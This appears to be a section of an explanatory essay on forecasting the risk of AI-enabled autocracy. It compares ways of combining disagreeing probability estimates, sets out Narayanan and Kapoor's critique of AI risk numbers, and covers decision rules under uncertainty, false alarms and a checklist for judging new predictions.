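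Estimates of 1% and 5% need not be interchangeable guesses. The Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass killing around the world, quotes research in which forecasters of international affairs could reliably distinguish a 5% chance from a 2% chance. Precise numbers helped them most when the probabilities were very small. However, those forecasters could learn from many earlier questions whose outcomes were known.

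### Combining forecasts that disagree

A group's forecast can also depend heavily on how somebody combines its members' answers. Suppose three forecasters give an event 0.01%, 2% and 30%.

| Rule | How it works | Result | Result if the lowest forecast is 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the probabilities and divide by three | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Median | Take the middle forecast | 2% | 2% |
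| Geometric mean of odds | Multiply the odds, take the cube root and convert back to a probability | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The arithmetic mean of a group's probability estimates depends mostly on the highest estimate, and it barely changes if a sceptic answers one in a million instead of one in a thousand. The geometric mean is sensitive to that difference, but a single answer of zero makes the result zero, however many other people disagree.

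*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean of probabilities. If one expert is right and nobody knows which, the correct probability is the average of the experts' probabilities. The geometric mean of odds can also give inconsistent answers. Suppose three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and each gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, and the total is about 97% instead of 100%.

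A commenter replied with a lottery example to show how one outlier can dominate the mean. If nine people put the chance that a ticket wins at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, the mean is about 1 in 100, which makes tickets look like a very good investment. Another commenter pointed to data from Metaculus, where the median and the geometric mean beat the mean on yes-or-no questions. This is good evidence for ordinary questions, but it is weaker for events that have never happened, because there is no record to check whether the outlier is mistaken or is the only person who has understood the problem.

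For AI autocracy, the choice of averaging method matters most for the chance of a successful seizure. The table's low and high values for that chance, 0.2% and 8%, have a mean of 4.1% and a geometric mean of odds of 1.3%. With the other inputs at their middle values, the total is about 1.7% using the mean and 0.9% using the geometric mean of odds. The mean is better for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected harm rises in proportion to the probability. Anyone publishing a combined forecast should also show the separate answers.

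### Are such numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: with past cases, with a reliable theory, or with a personal judgement the sceptic has reason to trust. No past cases are similar enough to extinction by AI. Physicists have a theory of asteroid impacts that lets them extrapolate from thousands of small ones to rare large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how companies and governments will handle AI. That leaves personal judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave AI extinction at least a 12% chance, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave it practically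 zero.

They also doubt that track records can show whom to trust. They imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and a second who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million questions to show that the first is better with a logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score. In practice, nobody could then detect that the second forecaster overestimates rare risks.

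Those figures are so large mainly because the two forecasters agree on 99% of the questions. If a test included only events that one forecaster put at one in a million and the other at 1%, about 300 non-events in a row would favour the first by 20 to 1. Better tests could therefore reduce the problem a great deal, but they couldn't show that skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to AI.

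Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting its dangers, and logarithmic scoring gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that happens, so unsure forecasters have reason to guess high. They also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that wants to stop developers from releasing open models would therefore have to give them a better justification than a forecaster's hunch.

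Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies less to AI autocracy than to extinction. Part of the autocracy estimate can draw on past cases of democracies breaking down, and people will be around in 2030 to check the outcome. But the objection fully applies to the most important input, the chance that somebody succeeds in using very capable AI to seize power. Quoting 1.1% without the table behind it would make a guess look like a measurement.

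One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in their claim that restricting AI is unnecessary or would increase the danger. The reader agreed with them that policies should be helpful even if the risk is negligible, but added that policies should also be helpful if it is high. This is a fair criticism. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that those who want to limit people's freedom have to prove their case, but that principle is about who must justify a policy and doesn't reduce the risk.

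Another reader pointed out that high and low estimates alike depend on how much people are expected to do to prevent the harm. An asteroid is less likely to cause human extinction if people would deflect it, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection programme because the risk is low. Similarly, the risk of AI autocracy might be as low as 1% only because people are working to prevent it. Forecasters usually assume some response to AI without stating how much. LEAP's median expert, for instance, gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

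A forecast without numbers is still a guess, and it can hide disagreement. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think that figure is about a thousand times too high for the label, and they take her remark as evidence that people misread probabilities. But if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have discovered the disagreement.

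### Decisions that survive the disagreement

A government can sometimes choose a policy without knowing whether a risk is 1% or 5%. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models used in climate economics, describes two rules for choosing when people can't agree on probabilities. The max-min rule picks the option with the least bad worst case. The min-max regret rule looks at how far each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

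The table below applies both of them to three invented policies. The units are arbitrary, and 100 is the harm from an AI autocracy that nobody tried to prevent.

| Policy | Result if there is no danger | Result if an AI autocracy is on the way | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −100 | 70 |
| Let outsiders inspect AI that gives orders to police and officials | −0.2 | −40 | 10 |
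| Halt AI development | −30 | −30 | 30 |

Max-min favours the halt, because its worst result, −30, is the least bad. Min-max regret favours inspections, which have little downside if the danger is imaginary and prevent most of the harm if it is real. Someone willing to use probabilities would choose inspections if they put the chance that the danger is real anywhere between about 0.3% and 75%. Forecasters at 1% and 6.5% would therefore both choose inspections, while one at 0.1% would do nothing.

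This conclusion depends on the invented results. Inspectors who answered to the president could give the president more control over AI companies, and the policy might then do more harm than good. Debating who appoints the inspectors can be more useful than debating small refinements to a forecast.

Some economists have calculated how much it would be worth paying to avoid extinction. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values removing a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI would be worthwhile in most of the scenarios considered, even with no weight given to future generations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the worthwhile spending at 10% of consumption or more for a risk of about 1%, partly because it assumes that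 the spending would eliminate the risk.

These results hold under many economic assumptions, but not across the full range of disputed probabilities. If the risk were one in a million, Jones's $100,000 would fall to $10. The results also concern risks that would kill everyone, whereas most people would survive an AI autocracy.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends first funding measures that are valuable in many scenarios, such as monitoring and standards for testing AI. It warns that under the shortest credible timelines, many preparations might not be ready in time. For a 2029 deadline, a rule that an existing regulator can enforce next year is more useful than a better institution that opens in 2031.

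### The cost of false alarms

Even a good warning system for rare events can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of governments are preparing an AI-assisted seizure of power, and a watchdog raises the alarm for 90% of those and 10% of the rest. If it raises the alarm about a government, the probability that the government is preparing a seizure is 0.9%/(0.9% + 9.9%), or about 8%, so eleven alarms in twelve would be false.

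Acting on such an alarm is sensible if the response would do less than about a twelfth of the harm it would prevent. Publishing an audit easily meets that standard. Suspending an elected government would do too much harm, and emergency powers meant to stop a suspected AI coup could help someone else carry one out.

False alarms also make people less likely to respond to later warnings. If each one leads a fifth of the remaining listeners to stop responding, about a third are left after five. Forecasters can limit the damage by saying "about 1%" when they mean 1%, since an uneventful 2029 would then not discredit them. Those who announce that democracy will end by a certain date and later move the date, as Ehrlich did with his famines, make it harder for others to be taken seriously. Permanent safeguards have an advantage because they work even if nobody believes an alarm.

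### Checking a new prediction

New forecasts of AI autocracy or mass disempowerment will keep appearing before 2030. These checks take a few minutes and catch most of the mistakes that matter:

- Write down what would have to happen, and by what date, for the prediction to be wrong. If nothing would, ignore the number.
- Check whether AI has to be necessary for the outcome or only present.
- Look for an "if", and multiply by the probability of whatever it assumes.
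- Ask how much of the risk falls before the deadline, and why.
- Compare the figure with the ordinary risk of breakdown for the same countries over the same period.
- Find out whether the people who agree with the forecast reached it separately.
- For a group forecast, ask for the individual answers and the rule that combined them.
- Multiply the probability by three, then divide it by three. If the best decision stays the same, stop arguing about the number.
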